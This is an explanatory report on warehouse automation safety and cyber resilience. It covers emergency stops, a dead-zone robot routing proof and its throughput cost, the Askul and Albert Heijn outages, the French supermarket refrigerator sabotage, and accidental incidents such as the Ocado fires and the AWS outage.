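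The stop button on the vehicle should work for anyone without a password, because a worker who sees someone about to be crushed has no time to log in. The operator can restrict restarts, which are less urgent, and can check who sends a stop command over the network.

The cost of false alarms depends on how much of the site each one stops. If a false alarm occurs *n* times an hour, each halt lasts *r* hours and affects a share *s* of the fleet, the share of working time lost is

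*L* = *n* × *r* × *s*

If a false alarm stops the whole fleet for ten minutes every hour, the fleet loses 17% of its working time. If the same alarm stops only three of 100 vehicles, the loss is 0.5%, plus any delay to the vehicles behind them. Limiting the area of each stop therefore reduces lost time even when nobody can prevent the false alarms.

Frequent false stops also create a safety risk, because staff under pressure may start to ignore alarms or cover a scanner that keeps halting the line. The regulation requires protective devices that are hard to bypass, but managers also have to treat repeated false stops as a possible attack instead of a nuisance.

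### Loads, aisles and chilled goods

When the vehicles stop, the goods stay wherever the vehicles are, and any vehicle with a raised pallet has to keep holding it up. According to ANSI, ISO 3691-4 requires loads to stay within set limits during an emergency or protective stop. Makers can meet this requirement with clamps or mechanical locks. The brakes must also work when the power fails. These rules protect people from falling loads, but they don't help operators get a raised pallet down.

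Stopped vehicles can block aisles for pickers who might otherwise continue by hand. They can also block an escape route or keep a fire door from closing. An operator can reduce this risk by never releasing a route that ends in a doorway, so a vehicle that loses contact stops before or after it. This doesn't help with an emergency stop, which can halt a vehicle anywhere. Staff then need a way to move it by hand, and many vehicles have a manual or maintenance mode for this.

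Chilled goods are safe for longer if they are still in the cold store, because stopping the vehicles doesn't normally switch off the cooling. The trouble is with pallets on their way to the dock. Suppose a vehicle stops with 500 kg of fish at 2°C in a hall at 20°C. If the pallet has 6 square metres of exposed surface and each square metre takes in 5 watts per degree of difference, the heat flow is

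6 × 5 × 18 = 540 watts

It takes roughly 3,500 joules to warm a kilogram of fish by one degree, so the average temperature would rise by one degree in about 54 minutes. The outer boxes would warm much faster than those in the middle. An operator could fetch such pallets first, as long as the stock system still shows where they are.

Restarting the vehicles may take longer than dealing with the original alarm. If each vehicle needs two minutes of a person's attention, one person needs more than three hours to restart 100.

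### Closing part of the floor

Ogorelysheva and colleagues propose an alternative to stopping the whole fleet. When something goes wrong, the control system closes only a small rectangle of the floor there, called a dead zone. Robots elsewhere keep working, but a robot already inside must stay there because nobody knows whether letting it out is safe.

The simpler version leaves the routes of approaching robots unchanged. A robot whose route crosses the zone drives in and stops, and the others continue. The planner then routes new jobs around the zone.

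In the second version, a robot outside the zone follows its route to the ring of cells surrounding the zone, drives anticlockwise along the ring without waiting, and rejoins its route on the other side. It may get there earlier or later than planned, which could put it in another robot's way.

The paper proves that working robots can't collide if the original plan always keeps them far enough apart. Let *P* be the number of cells in the ring, including the corners. For a zone of *w* by *h* cells,

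*P* = 2(*w* + *h*) + 4

The required distance is 2*P* + 1 cells:

| Zone | Ring, *P* | Required distance, 2*P* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 × 3 | 16 | 33 |

The proof first shows that a detour never puts a robot more than *P* cells from its planned position. Suppose the robot has driven *m* cells around the ring. Completing the loop would return it to its entry point in *P* − *m* more moves, so it is at most *P* − *m* cells from that point. On its old route it would have been at most *m* cells from the same point, so the two positions are at most (*P* − *m*) + *m* = *P* cells apart. After the detour, the robot may be up to *P* steps early or late, which again puts it at most *P* cells from its planned position. If a detour would change the timing by more than *P* steps, the robot stops in the zone instead.

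If the plan keeps two robots at least 2*P* + 1 cells apart, they never occupy the same cell, because each can move at most *P* cells closer to the other. They also can't collide by swapping neighbouring cells, because the plan separates their visits to those cells in time. Even if one robot is *P* steps late and the other *P* steps early, the second arrives too late for a swap.

The guarantee covers one rectangular zone at a time, up to a preset size and away from the edge of the floor. It assumes that all robots move at the same speed and that messages arrive without delay. It does not cover collisions inside the zone, which matters for the simpler version because that version may send a second robot into a zone that already holds one.

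If a worker is injured, sending robots into the zone is a poor response. Their scanners should stop them, but it would be better if they waited outside.

### What the proof costs in output

Ogorelysheva and colleagues simulated the responses on a floor of 50 by 50 cells for 1,000 steps. They announced the zone at a random moment between roughly a sixth and a third of the way through, and repeated each setting 30 times. With 15 robots, the fleet finished about this many jobs:

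| Response | 1 × 1 zone | 3 × 3 zone | Collisions between working robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole fleet | 50 | 50 | None in the model |
| Stop only the affected robots | 210 | 210 | Ruled out by the original plan |
| Detour, robots 2*P* + 1 apart | 74 | 38 | Ruled out by the proof |
| Detour, robots *P* + 1 apart | 120 | 75 | None found, but no proof |
| Detour, robots 0.5*P* apart | 160 | 125 | In 3% of runs with 25 robots and a 1 × 1 zone |

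Stopping only the affected robots lost one or two of them per run and kept output close to that of an undisturbed fleet. The proven-safe detours lost at most the robot already inside the zone but finished far fewer jobs, because robots had to keep their spacing even before anything went wrong. With a 1 by 1 zone, only five or six robots could be on the floor at once, and with a 3 by 3 zone only two or three, while the rest waited at the edge.

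With five or six robots, each one has more than 400 cells to itself. Li and colleagues' densest simulated floor had fewer than three free cells per robot. A warehouse with a dense fleet would have to park most of its robots to adopt the wider spacing.

The full stop looks worse in the table than it would in a warehouse, because the simulated fleet never restarts. It finished about 50 jobs and lost about 175, so an undisturbed fleet would have finished about 225, or 0.225 per step. If the fleet restarted at full speed after *r* steps, it would finish roughly

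225 − 0.225*r*

jobs. This beats the 74 jobs of the proven-safe detours for any stop shorter than about 670 steps, or two-thirds of the whole run. With a 3 by 3 zone, the fleet that stopped for good still finished more jobs than the one with proven-safe detours. Stopping only the affected robots holds up much better, since a full stop would have to end within about 65 steps to match it.

The estimate ignores collisions and queues that a full stop causes. The floor also lacked the narrow aisles of a real warehouse, where a closed cell can cut off everything behind it. The general pattern was the same on larger floors with up to 100 robots.

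Fault-tolerant planners can also provide a guarantee. Ogorelysheva and colleagues cite a method by Okumura and Tixeuil that prepares backup paths in advance, so that healthy robots can switch to them when another robot breaks down. The method doesn't impose the same fixed spacing. However, the planner has to prepare for every possible pattern of breakdowns, and the method covers stopped robots but not areas whose condition is unknown.

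The dead-zone paper doesn't discuss attackers. Its proof assumes the planner keeps the required spacing and calculates detours correctly, which a compromised planner might not do. The model also assumes every alarm is true. An attacker who can announce false zones could close several at once, and the proof doesn't cover robots that have to avoid more than one zone at a time.

False zones would do less harm than a false fleet-wide stop. If each zone traps one or two robots, an attacker would need dozens of zones to halt a fleet of 100, while a single press of a fleet-wide button halts it at once. Attackers could do more harm by placing a zone in front of a dock door or the only way into an aisle, so operators most need a second source, such as a camera, to confirm alarms there. The fleet-wide button is still useful when nobody knows which robots or systems to trust.

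## Cyberattacks that hit warehouses and stored goods

In October 2026 the Dutch-Belgian supermarket group Ahold Delhaize noticed suspicious activity in its network and switched off several of its own systems rather than keep using ones it couldn't trust. This stopped work in some of its distribution centres. Askul, a Japanese seller of office and household supplies, didn't have that choice a year earlier, because attackers encrypted the software that ran its warehouses.

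Both incidents mainly kept goods from moving. The best evidence on ruined goods comes from French supermarkets, where, a few hours after Ahold Delhaize's shutdown, attackers made refrigerators heat their contents.

### Askul's two months without its logistics systems

On 19 October 2025, the Japanese retailer Askul discovered ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's systems so that the attacker can demand payment. Askul's notice to investors the next day, *ランサムウェア感染によるシステム障害発生について* (2025), reported that the company had stopped taking and shipping orders on its two services for businesses and on Lohaco, its shop for consumers. The Record's *Japanese retailer Askul halts online orders, shipments after ransomware attack* adds that Askul cancelled existing shipments and suspended new registrations.

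Askul's operation was large and highly automated. The slides by 服部 show ten main centres that together offer same-day or next-day delivery across Japan. The company has yearly sales of ¥481.1 billion and about 5.69 million business customer accounts, according to Trend Micro's *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く*, an analysis of the detailed report Askul published on 12 December.

Ryohin Keikaku, which runs the Muji shops, and the department store company Sogo & Seibu also depended on Askul's warehouses, having hired it to handle their logistics. Both announced delivery problems, although the attackers had broken into Askul's systems, not theirs.

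According to Askul's December report, the halt lasted so long because the ransomware encrypted several systems that manage and run the distribution centres, which would normally include the WMS. In its yearly sustainability report, Askul (2026) also describes widespread failures centred on the logistics systems. Trend Micro's analysis mentions no damage to vehicles, cranes or conveyors. The machines probably stood idle because nothing was sending them tasks.

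The company came back in stages:

| Date | Days after the ransomware ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 10 | Askul began trial shipments of some products |
| First week of November | About 2 weeks | Customers could order by fax |
| 3 December | 45 | Online sales resumed |
| 17 December | 59 | Two centres shipped with the logistics system again |

The fax service and the 45 days come from the news aggregator Briefly's *E-tailer resumes sales 45 days after ransomware attack*. The last row comes from a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji, carried by Adnkronos as *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025). The two centres were in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, and the other eight were to follow gradually.

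Accounts of the attack differ on how long Askul was down. Customers could buy online again after 45 days, while Askul says shipping stopped for about two months. The centres worked without their usual software for those two months, although the trial shipments began after ten days.

### Ordering by fax

At first, Askul accepted only limited orders by fax and prioritized essential items, SC Media reports. Faxes bypass the web shop, so the company could take orders while it was still checking its servers. But someone has to read every page, and warehouse workers still need to know where the goods are.

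Working by hand is much easier with a short list of products. If a site sells 500 products, staff can put them together near the packing benches, count them and learn where each one is. They could not do this with tens of thousands of products spread through an automated storage system, where a person can't reach many of the bins. A short list also lets the company choose the goods its customers need most.

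FilingReader's *Askul services rebound after ransomware attack* (2025) reports that the number of products customers could order as single items rose from 500 to about 16,000 by 15 December. Software wrote this summary from company filings, so the figures need checking against the original. The first centres returned to the logistics system two days later, and Askul may have opened the longer list in preparation for that restart. The increase therefore does not show that people were handling 16,000 products without the logistics system.

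### One password and one data centre

The attackers got in on 5 June 2025, 136 days before the ransomware ran. They used the name and password of an administrator account that Askul had given to a contractor. Askul normally required a second proof of identity but had made an exception for this account. Askul does not know exactly how the password leaked.

Several experts in the MIT study had recommended requiring a second proof of identity from suppliers. Askul had this measure in place almost everywhere, but an attacker needs only one account without it. For a warehouse that has to give the makers of its cranes, robots and software access to its systems, a list of the accounts without this protection may be more useful than a general policy.

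In the ransomware cases that Trend Micro helped clean up between 2019 and 2024, attackers spent an average of about seven days inside the victim's network before encrypting anything. Some finish in less than half a day, often over a night or weekend, while others search for valuable data for two or three weeks. The attackers who hit Askul spent more than four months inside, and the company had nobody watching its systems around the clock.

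Askul had more than 19 weeks to catch the attackers. An earlier alarm would have cost far less than any workaround, but only if someone had been there to act on it.

The attackers also copied about 740,000 sets of records, according to Jiji's count in Adnkronos' *Askul Suffers 740,000 Sets of Data Breached after Cyberattack* (2025). Roughly 590,000 concerned business customers and 130,000 concerned Lohaco customers. Askul found no leak of consumers' credit card details. It says it never contacted the attackers and paid no ransom. SC Media attributes the attack to RansomHouse, a group that extorts money from companies.

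Askul's halt lasted much longer because the ransomware encrypted both its logistics systems and their backups, which the company kept in the same data centre. Askul admitted that it had not designed its backups with ransomware in mind.

Trend Micro distinguishes three levels of preparation. A company at the lowest level keeps its backups on the same network as the originals. A company at the next level also keeps a backup that is disconnected from the network, and one at the highest level has also practised restoring its systems from that backup. Trend Micro places Askul at the lowest level. Practice is especially important for a warehouse because the stock record starts to go out of date as soon as people move goods by hand. For example, a backup from Saturday night won't include orders faxed on Monday.

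There is a rough way to see how much business was at stake. Sales of ¥481.1 billion a year come to about ¥1.3 billion a day, so 45 days represent

481.1 × 45 / 365 ≈ ¥59 billion

The loss was surely smaller than this, because some customers waited and ordered later, others bought by fax, and the yearly figure covers the whole group. On the other hand, sales almost certainly did not return to normal on the day the website reopened, and the calculation leaves out the cost of rebuilding the systems.

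### Albert Heijn stops its own centres

Albert Heijn, owned by Ahold Delhaize, has about 38% of the Dutch supermarket market. Its computer problems began on the afternoon of Sunday, 11 October 2026, according to an EFE report in Infobae, *Problema informático deja estanterías vacías y paraliza reparto de supermercado neerlandés* (2026). The company disconnected several systems as a precaution, and its chief executive, Margaret Versteden-van Duijn, told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that this had stopped work completely in some distribution centres.

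Ahold Delhaize's website, app and customer service were unavailable and home deliveries stopped, but shops stayed open and customers could still pay as usual. The Brussels Times' *A louse in a house* reports that the company shut down its entire digital infrastructure, which seems too strong given that shops kept working.

NOS reported that the group had detected unidentified traffic from servers in the United States, Poland, Moldova and Turkey. RMF24's *Cyberatak na sieć supermarketów w Holandii. Wykorzystano serwery w Polsce?* points out that these locations are weak evidence of where the attackers were, because attackers can route their traffic through other countries. Security expert Pim Takkenberg added that the locations don't show how far the intruders got either.

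For several days the company called the event only a "cybersecurity incident". On 19 October it went to the police and confirmed that outsiders had acted maliciously, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Cyber Incident Leaves Online Shoppers Facing at Least 11 Days*. It did not say who they were or what they had done, and by then it had found no evidence that they had taken sensitive data. Versteden-van Duijn described the search as looking for "traces the size of a louse in a house".

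Several of Albert Heijn's centres were running again by Tuesday, 13 October, and the company sent extra deliveries to the shops. RetailDetail's *Les centres de distribution d'Albert Heijn seront à nouveau opérationnels aujourd'hui* reports that at 11:20 the next morning, Albert Heijn said all its centres should be working by the end of the day. Regular deliveries of long-life goods had resumed, and the company was still working on fresh food.

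It is unclear whether the halted centres were robotic. Albert Heijn has seven large centres and did not say which had stopped. The Brussels Times names only Tilburg as badly affected and does not describe its machinery. The incident therefore can't show whether robotic centres cope better or worse than others when they lose their software, but it does show that a centre full of goods can stop without anyone touching its machines.

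### Full warehouses and the wrong peppers

Albert Heijn's centres had plenty of stock during the shutdown, but no way to work out which shop needed what. Daan Heijnk, editor of the trade publication Distrifood, told The Brussels Times that the shops hold no stock of their own and receive their goods on the day. After the systems went down on Sunday, the shops had little to fill the gaps on Monday.

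Staff sent out what they had. Some shops had shelves full of bananas but no other fruit or vegetables, or red peppers but no peppers of any other colour. NOS cited a source familiar with the company's logistics, who said fresh products left the centres before anyone knew for certain where they would end up.

The centres lost their connection to the shops' orders, but people decided to keep the trucks moving and guessed what to send. Goods went astray as a result, although nobody is known to have changed any orders. The loss of availability therefore led to a loss of integrity.

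That may still have been a sensible decision. Lettuce is worth little after three days in the warehouse, but a shop that receives it by mistake can still sell it. The argument is weaker for pasta, which keeps its value during a delay, and weaker still for medicines or anything else that could hurt the wrong recipient.

Belgian supermarkets coped better, although Albert Heijn's shops there usually get their goods from Tilburg. The company supplied them from other Dutch centres and kept the shelves stocked at a lower level. Operators of Delhaize supermarkets, another chain in the group, brought back an older ordering system on Friday, 16 October, while the normal one remained off, according to The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn to resume online orders on Friday*. An older system is a useful fallback only if it doesn't share the normal one's servers or passwords, and the group has not said whether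 this one did.

Home delivery took longest to recover. The website and app returned on 18 October, but Albert Heijn cancelled all orders up to 22 October and planned to restart deliveries gradually from 23 October. The company has not explained the delay. One likely reason is that a household order needs dozens of particular items in the right bag, whereas a shop can usually still use a delivery with missing or wrong items.

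The difference from Askul is large:

| Milestone | Askul | Albert Heijn |
|---|---|---|
| Some goods leave the centres again | 10 days | 2 days |
| Centres work with their normal systems | 59 days for the first two of ten | 3 days for all, as announced |
| Customers can order online | 45 days | 12 days, as planned |

Askul had to rebuild systems that attackers had encrypted, while Albert Heijn had to check and restart systems it had switched off itself. This difference probably accounts for most of the gap. It doesn't prove that the shutdown prevented encryption at Albert Heijn, because the intruders might never have reached the logistics systems or might not have intended to encrypt anything.

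### What the shutdown cost

On 14 October, Cor Molenaar, an emeritus professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam, estimated the damage to Albert Heijn at around €10 million and warned that it could grow quickly. With its third-quarter results, Ahold Delhaize forecast that the whole group would lose €200–250 million in sales in the fourth quarter and €75–100 million in underlying operating profit, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The profit figure excludes the cost of responding to the attack and restoring the systems.

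The lost sales are only about 1% of what the group sells in a quarter, judging by its third-quarter sales of €23.1 billion. The lost profit is 8% to 11% of the third quarter's €946 million. Supermarkets normally earn little on each sale, in this case

946 / 23,100 ≈ 4 cents per euro

In the forecast, each euro of lost sales reduces profit by 30 to 50 cents. Wages, rent and trucks still cost money when goods don't move, and food spoils. Ahold Delhaize has not broken the loss down by cause, so it's impossible to say how much came from the distribution centres, the missing home deliveries or the American chains, whose websites were still down on 19 October.

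Attacks on two British retailers went further. One disrupted Marks & Spencer's online services for four months in 2025 and contributed to an estimated £300 million fall in operating profit. The Co-op had trouble with deliveries and ran short of fresh food in some shops, which cost it more than £200 million in sales. *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, gives both figures and describes the attacks as reported extortion attempts. Neither figure separates warehouse losses from those in the rest of the business.

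These figures allow a rough estimate of when a precautionary shutdown is worthwhile. Let *S* be its cost, *A* the cost of a full attack and *q* the chance that a full attack would follow if the company did nothing. Shutting down pays on average if *q* × *A* is greater than *S*, or

*q* > *S* / *A*

With Ahold Delhaize's €75–100 million as *S* and Marks & Spencer's £300 million (about €356 million at the exchange rates The Business Times used) as *A*, the shutdown was worthwhile if the chance of a full attack was above 21% to 28%. Ahold Delhaize is much larger than Marks & Spencer, so a full attack would probably have cost it more. If *A* were €700 million, the threshold would fall to between 11% and 14%.

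The estimate generously assumes that a shutdown always prevents the attack, and it leaves out the response costs on both sides. It also treats the shutdown as all-or-nothing. A company that could cut off its office systems while its distribution centres kept running on local copies of the orders would have a much smaller *S*, and could justify acting on weaker suspicions.

If a company reliably halts its centres at the first suspicious traffic, an attacker who only wants empty shelves can trigger that precaution instead of using ransomware. A false alarm can stop a fleet of robots in much the same way.

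### Refrigerators that heated the food

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took control of Danfoss and Dixell refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites through web pages open to the internet. According to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026), the attackers removed the limit on defrosting and switched off the temperature alerts.

Ice builds up on a freezer's cooling coils, so the controller periodically warms them to melt it, ordinarily for about two hours a day in total. With no limit on defrosting, the warming went on for hours, and temperatures rose to as much as 50°C. The attackers used a command the equipment already had, which is harmless when it runs briefly. A robot could be misused in much the same way if it received a correctly formatted order for the wrong shelf.

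The manager of the Intermarché supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

Five hours is long enough to spoil a great deal of food. Take the 500 kg pallet of fish from the example of a stopped vehicle, again starting at 2°C. In a room at 50°C, its average temperature *T* after *t* hours is

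*T* = 50 − 48 × exp(−*t* / 16.2)

where exp is the exponential function. The 48 is the initial difference between the room and the fish, and 16.2 hours is the time constant, which comes from dividing the pallet's heat capacity by the rate at which it takes in heat. The average passes 8°C after a little over two hours and reaches about 15°C after five. The outer boxes would be far warmer. The real cold rooms took hours to heat up, so actual pallets would have warmed more slowly than this, and food on open shelves faster.

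Some sites had no warning, but Jérémy Béziaud, who manages an Intermarché in Normandy, told Bloomberg that monitoring teams had alerted him to irregular temperatures that morning. By the time he arrived, his freezers were at 40°C. He had the equipment running again later that day but threw out all the fresh food, worth €3,000, because he could no longer be sure it was safe. He expected restocking to take nearly a week.

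A warning helps only if it comes from a device the attacker can't switch off and reaches someone who can act during the night. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would meet the first condition. In principle, an independent cut-out could do more by disconnecting the heaters above a set temperature, whatever the controller commanded. It would also protect people, since the overheated equipment started at least 15 fires by the official count and about 20 according to Clubic.

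### What the spoiled food was worth

Total food losses came to several tens of millions of euros, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026). If that means at least €20 million, the average is about €29,000 per site, nearly ten times what Béziaud threw away. Larger shops would have lost more, and some also lost their frozen stock. However, the total began as an early estimate by Intermarché's chief executive, who spoke of tens of millions within a day of the attack, before anyone could have counted the losses.

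The cost went beyond food, because refrigeration engineers had to inspect the equipment at each site and badly damaged cabinets needed replacing. According to La Gazette France's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite*, Intermarché also expected trouble with its insurers, which it said did not cover this kind of incident in shops.

A shop can reopen the same day because it has little stock and gets fresh deliveries. A refrigerated distribution centre would be harder to refill, since it holds the goods that shops use to replace their losses. If one cold store supplies 100 shops, an attack on its controllers could empty more shelves than an attack on any one shop. Some of the controllers used in shops are also used in cold stores and warehouses, so operators don't need to wait for such an attack before they act.

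### Supermarkets, not distribution centres

The French attack targeted 700 shops. French reports call them sites of the *grande distribution*, which means supermarket retail but is easy to mistranslate as distribution centres.

Intermarché and its sister chain Netto counted at least 300 affected shops, Carrefour 80, Monoprix about 30 and Coopérative U fewer than 100. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also lists the chains Leclerc, Casino and Metro among the victims, as well as butchers, an abattoir and several cooperative factories. It names no distribution centre, though some may have been among the remaining sites. The evidence from France concerns food in shops and small stores, with no robots involved.

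### The way in, and who was blamed

Early reports pointed to the software. The French cyber security agency, ANSSI, had identified a flaw in a Danish company's product, and Danfoss had disclosed serious flaws in the preceding months. Danfoss said the attackers had reached old models that no longer received updates.

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, later told a Senate committee that the attackers had not used the published flaws. They had found equipment that was open to the internet, with weak passwords and no particular protection, as Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* reports. His account is the more reliable one because he gave it after the agency had begun to investigate. It also makes Claroty's laboratory test with an AI model less relevant to this attack, since the test used flaws that the attackers apparently didn't need. Buying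 newer controllers would not help an operator who connects them to the internet with a weak password.

On 9 November France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the cyberattack on supermarket fridges and said that his ministry had summoned the Iranian ambassador, according to Khaleej Times' *France accuses IRGC of cyberattack on supermarket fridges, summons Iran ambassador* (2026). The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into the leader of Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Guards, and his two deputies, and asked for international arrest warrants.

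The unit also operates as CyberAv3ngers. American authorities blame it for breaking into at least 75 industrial controllers in late 2023, many of them at water utilities. Those devices were also open to the internet, and some still had their default passwords.

French investigators rely on several pieces of evidence:

- The servers behind the October attack had also been used to look for exposed Schneider Electric equipment. Several small French hydroelectric plants had such equipment attacked at the same time, with moderate effects.
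- Internet addresses led to devices in Iran, and the attackers' systems contained traces of Farsi.
- Claims of responsibility appeared on a channel called CyberbanNews from 13 October.
- The methods resembled the unit's earlier work.

Each clue could have an innocent explanation or be meant to mislead. Attackers can disguise an internet address, plant a few words in another language or claim someone else's work. The shared servers are harder to explain away. Clubic notes that a judicial investigation is not a conviction and that Iran usually denies such operations. France's attribution is a serious official finding, but no court has yet tested it.

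After the October attacks, a second wave on 1 and 2 November reached supermarkets in Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden. It affected more than 100 establishments, according to Head Topics' *France seeks arrest warrants for Iran Revolutionary Guards over supermarket fridge cyberattack*, which appears to carry a Reuters report. It also affected refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff moved some of the blood to other cold storage. This workaround requires spare cold space nearby, which a full warehouse may not have.

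In August, refrigerators had also failed at several shops on American military bases, and Pentagon investigators suspect a cyberattack. Reuters could not establish a link between those failures, the October attack and the November wave. Two days after Albert Heijn's shutdown, Versteden-van Duijn could not say whether it was connected with the attack in France. The two incidents began within hours of each other, but Albert Heijn halted its own logistics in response, while the attack in France spoiled food directly.

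### Reports that suggest more than happened

None of these attacks is a confirmed hijacking of a warehouse robot. *Askul data breach exposed over 700,000 records after ransomware attack* (Paganini, 2025) correctly reports major disruption to Askul's "automated logistics systems". Because Askul uses robots, readers could take this to mean that intruders steered them. Trend Micro's detailed analysis describes stolen data and encrypted servers, and nothing in it suggests that the attackers sent a command to a vehicle, crane or picking arm.

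Retelling can also change the date or certainty of an event. FilingReader's summary is time-stamped 16 December 2025 but uses the past tense for Askul's resumption of shipments on 17 December. The software had apparently rewritten a plan as a completed event. Shipments did resume on 17 December, as Jiji reported that day from the Tokyo centre. If Askul had postponed the restart, the summary would have been false, and other websites could have copied the error.

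A count of attacks based on such pages would contain errors. It could list the 700 French shops as warehouses and Askul as a case of hacked robots. A careful count would trace each claim to the company, an investigator or a reporter who spoke to one of them, and record what the attackers controlled separately from what stopped as a result.

Good evidence of a robot hijacking would be a log from the robot or its fleet manager showing movements that matched no order or operator command, together with proof that an intruder had access at the time. A robot driving into a rack isn't enough, because ordinary faults can cause that too.

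## Accidents and outages without an attacker

Warehouse robots have collided, caught fire and stood idle with no attacker involved. These failures are also evidence of what attacks can do, because much of the damage is the same whatever the cause. A picker can't work without a task list, whether ransomware or a programming mistake made it unavailable. Accidents are also better documented, since fire services and cloud companies publish timelines, while victims of attacks often keep theirs private.

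### The fire at Andover

Ocado, a British online grocer, ran hundreds of robots on top of two storage grids at its warehouse in Andover, in southern England. One grid was chilled and the other was at room temperature. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres deep. On 5 February 2019, a robot there caught fire while charging.

It was not an attack. Ocado, its insurers and the fire service traced the fire to an early type of battery charger, according to the trade magazine Logistics Manager. InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire* adds that the fault set light to the robot's plastic lid. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the sequence, partly from the warehouse's own cameras:

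| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Electrical arcing ignited the robot |
| 02:15 | An engineer saw the fire, which the automatic detection system had missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers came on |
| Soon after | Staff turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 02:45 | Staff called the fire service |

The grid had none of the forklift aisles that separate racks in an ordinary warehouse, so the fire reached closely packed goods in a place people couldn't enter. Firefighters from seven services tried hoses, foam and high-pressure lances over four days and still lost the whole building.

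The authority called the five-minute shut-off a significant factor because the fire grew a great deal in that time. It had a reason to stress the point, since its members were using the report to reaffirm its policy of promoting sprinklers. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a second report two months later, concluded that after the delay and the shut-off, no firefighting could have saved the building. The fire service was judging its own work, and its conclusion leaves open whether a call at 02:15 would have been early enough.

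The Andover centre had handled 30,000 orders a week before the fire. Ocado lost 10% of its capacity and more than £100 million, though most of the money was insured, according to ThisWeekinFM's *Ocado Deliver Update On Robo-Warehouse Inferno*. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the company planned to cut 400 jobs. To replace some of the lost capacity, Ocado sped up the expansion of its centre at Erith, in south-east London. It also built a replacement at Andover for up to 59,000 deliveries a week, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire*.

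The Andover fire shows what a fire from any cause can do in a dense grid. It is poor evidence that hackers could burn down a warehouse, because nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone could have caused the charger fault over a network. The engineers spent half an hour trying to deal with the fire before they called for help, and technicians who find a server behaving oddly may be just as tempted to fix it without telling anyone.

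### A smaller fire at Erith

After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots and added smoke detectors close to the machines. It also planned to add heat sensors to the room-temperature grid, like those in the chilled grid.

Another accidental fire started on 16 July 2021, when three robots collided on the grid at Erith. About 800 staff left the building, according to The Grocer, a trade magazine, and the sprinklers came on. Around 100 firefighters attended, and the London Fire Brigade called the fire "very deep seated", Logistics Manager reported.

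This time the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was working again on 18 July. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) credits fire-containment measures, many of which followed the company's 2019 safety review. This explanation is plausible, but Ocado was judging its own precautions. The two fires also had different causes, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the equipment and how much from staff following the right procedure.

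Less than 1% of the grid burned, but the whole site stopped. Erith handled about 150,000 orders a week, so a two-day halt affects up to

150,000 × 2 / 7 ≈ 43,000 orders

Ocado cancelled thousands of orders, and probably shipped or moved some of the rest. An attacker who started a small fire or triggered a convincing false fire alarm could expect to cause a similar halt.

The Erith collision is closer to what a cyberattack might cause than the Andover incident, since someone who controlled the robots' traffic might be able to make them collide. The wreck would look much the same if the cause were a worn wheel, a position error or a forged command. The sprinklers that limited the damage don't depend on the traffic software, as long as they have their own controls.

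Ocado's later faults were smaller and harder to interpret. Just before Christmas 2024, some London customers received their orders without the chilled or frozen food. RTIH's *No turkey for you! Ocado warehouse tech issues leave London customers* (2024) links this to Erith and quotes the company as saying "a temporary issue" affected a small proportion of orders. One customer said a driver had blamed a robot malfunction, but this is hearsay. In March 2025, a site near Tamworth cancelled orders over "operational issues". RTIH's *Customers fume as Ocado once again cancels grocery delivery orders* gives only one figure, 5,000 orders, which comes from a customer's post.

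Nothing suggests an attack in either case. But a company could use the same wording for a jammed lift, a software fault or an intruder, so outsiders can't tell which of them caused an incident.

### When Amazon's cloud failed

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, an accidental fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted thousands of websites and apps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

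One program writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of another program put the plans into effect independently, so that the service can survive the loss of a copy. That night, the copies interfered with each other:

1. One copy checked that its plan was up to date, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow copy, relying on its old check, overwrote the new plan with its own.
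4. The faster copy ran its usual clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database.

AWS ran extra copies of the software for reliability, but a clash between two of them caused the outage. The clash left an empty record that the software couldn't repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. During the fault, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its connection to many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all at once, the attempts took so long that they timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no set procedure for this. Its engineers held back new work and restarted parts of the system, then had to clear a further backlog of network settings.

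A warehouse could have the same trouble if hundreds of robots reconnect and a day's orders come in all at once. Restarting one zone at a time would be slower at first but would reduce the risk of a second collapse.

Amazon confirmed that the outage affected its shop and its subsidiaries, but didn't say what happened at its warehouses. GeekWire found customers whose parcels hadn't left the building on the day they were due. It also quoted a worker's post describing "an entire day of downtime", with staff standing by for ten hours in case the system returned. If the post is accurate, that site was probably idle long after engineers had repaired the original fault, because most of a ten-hour day shift would have come after the repair. These accounts are posts by individuals and don't mention robots, so they aren't enough to establish how many sites stopped or what the machines did.

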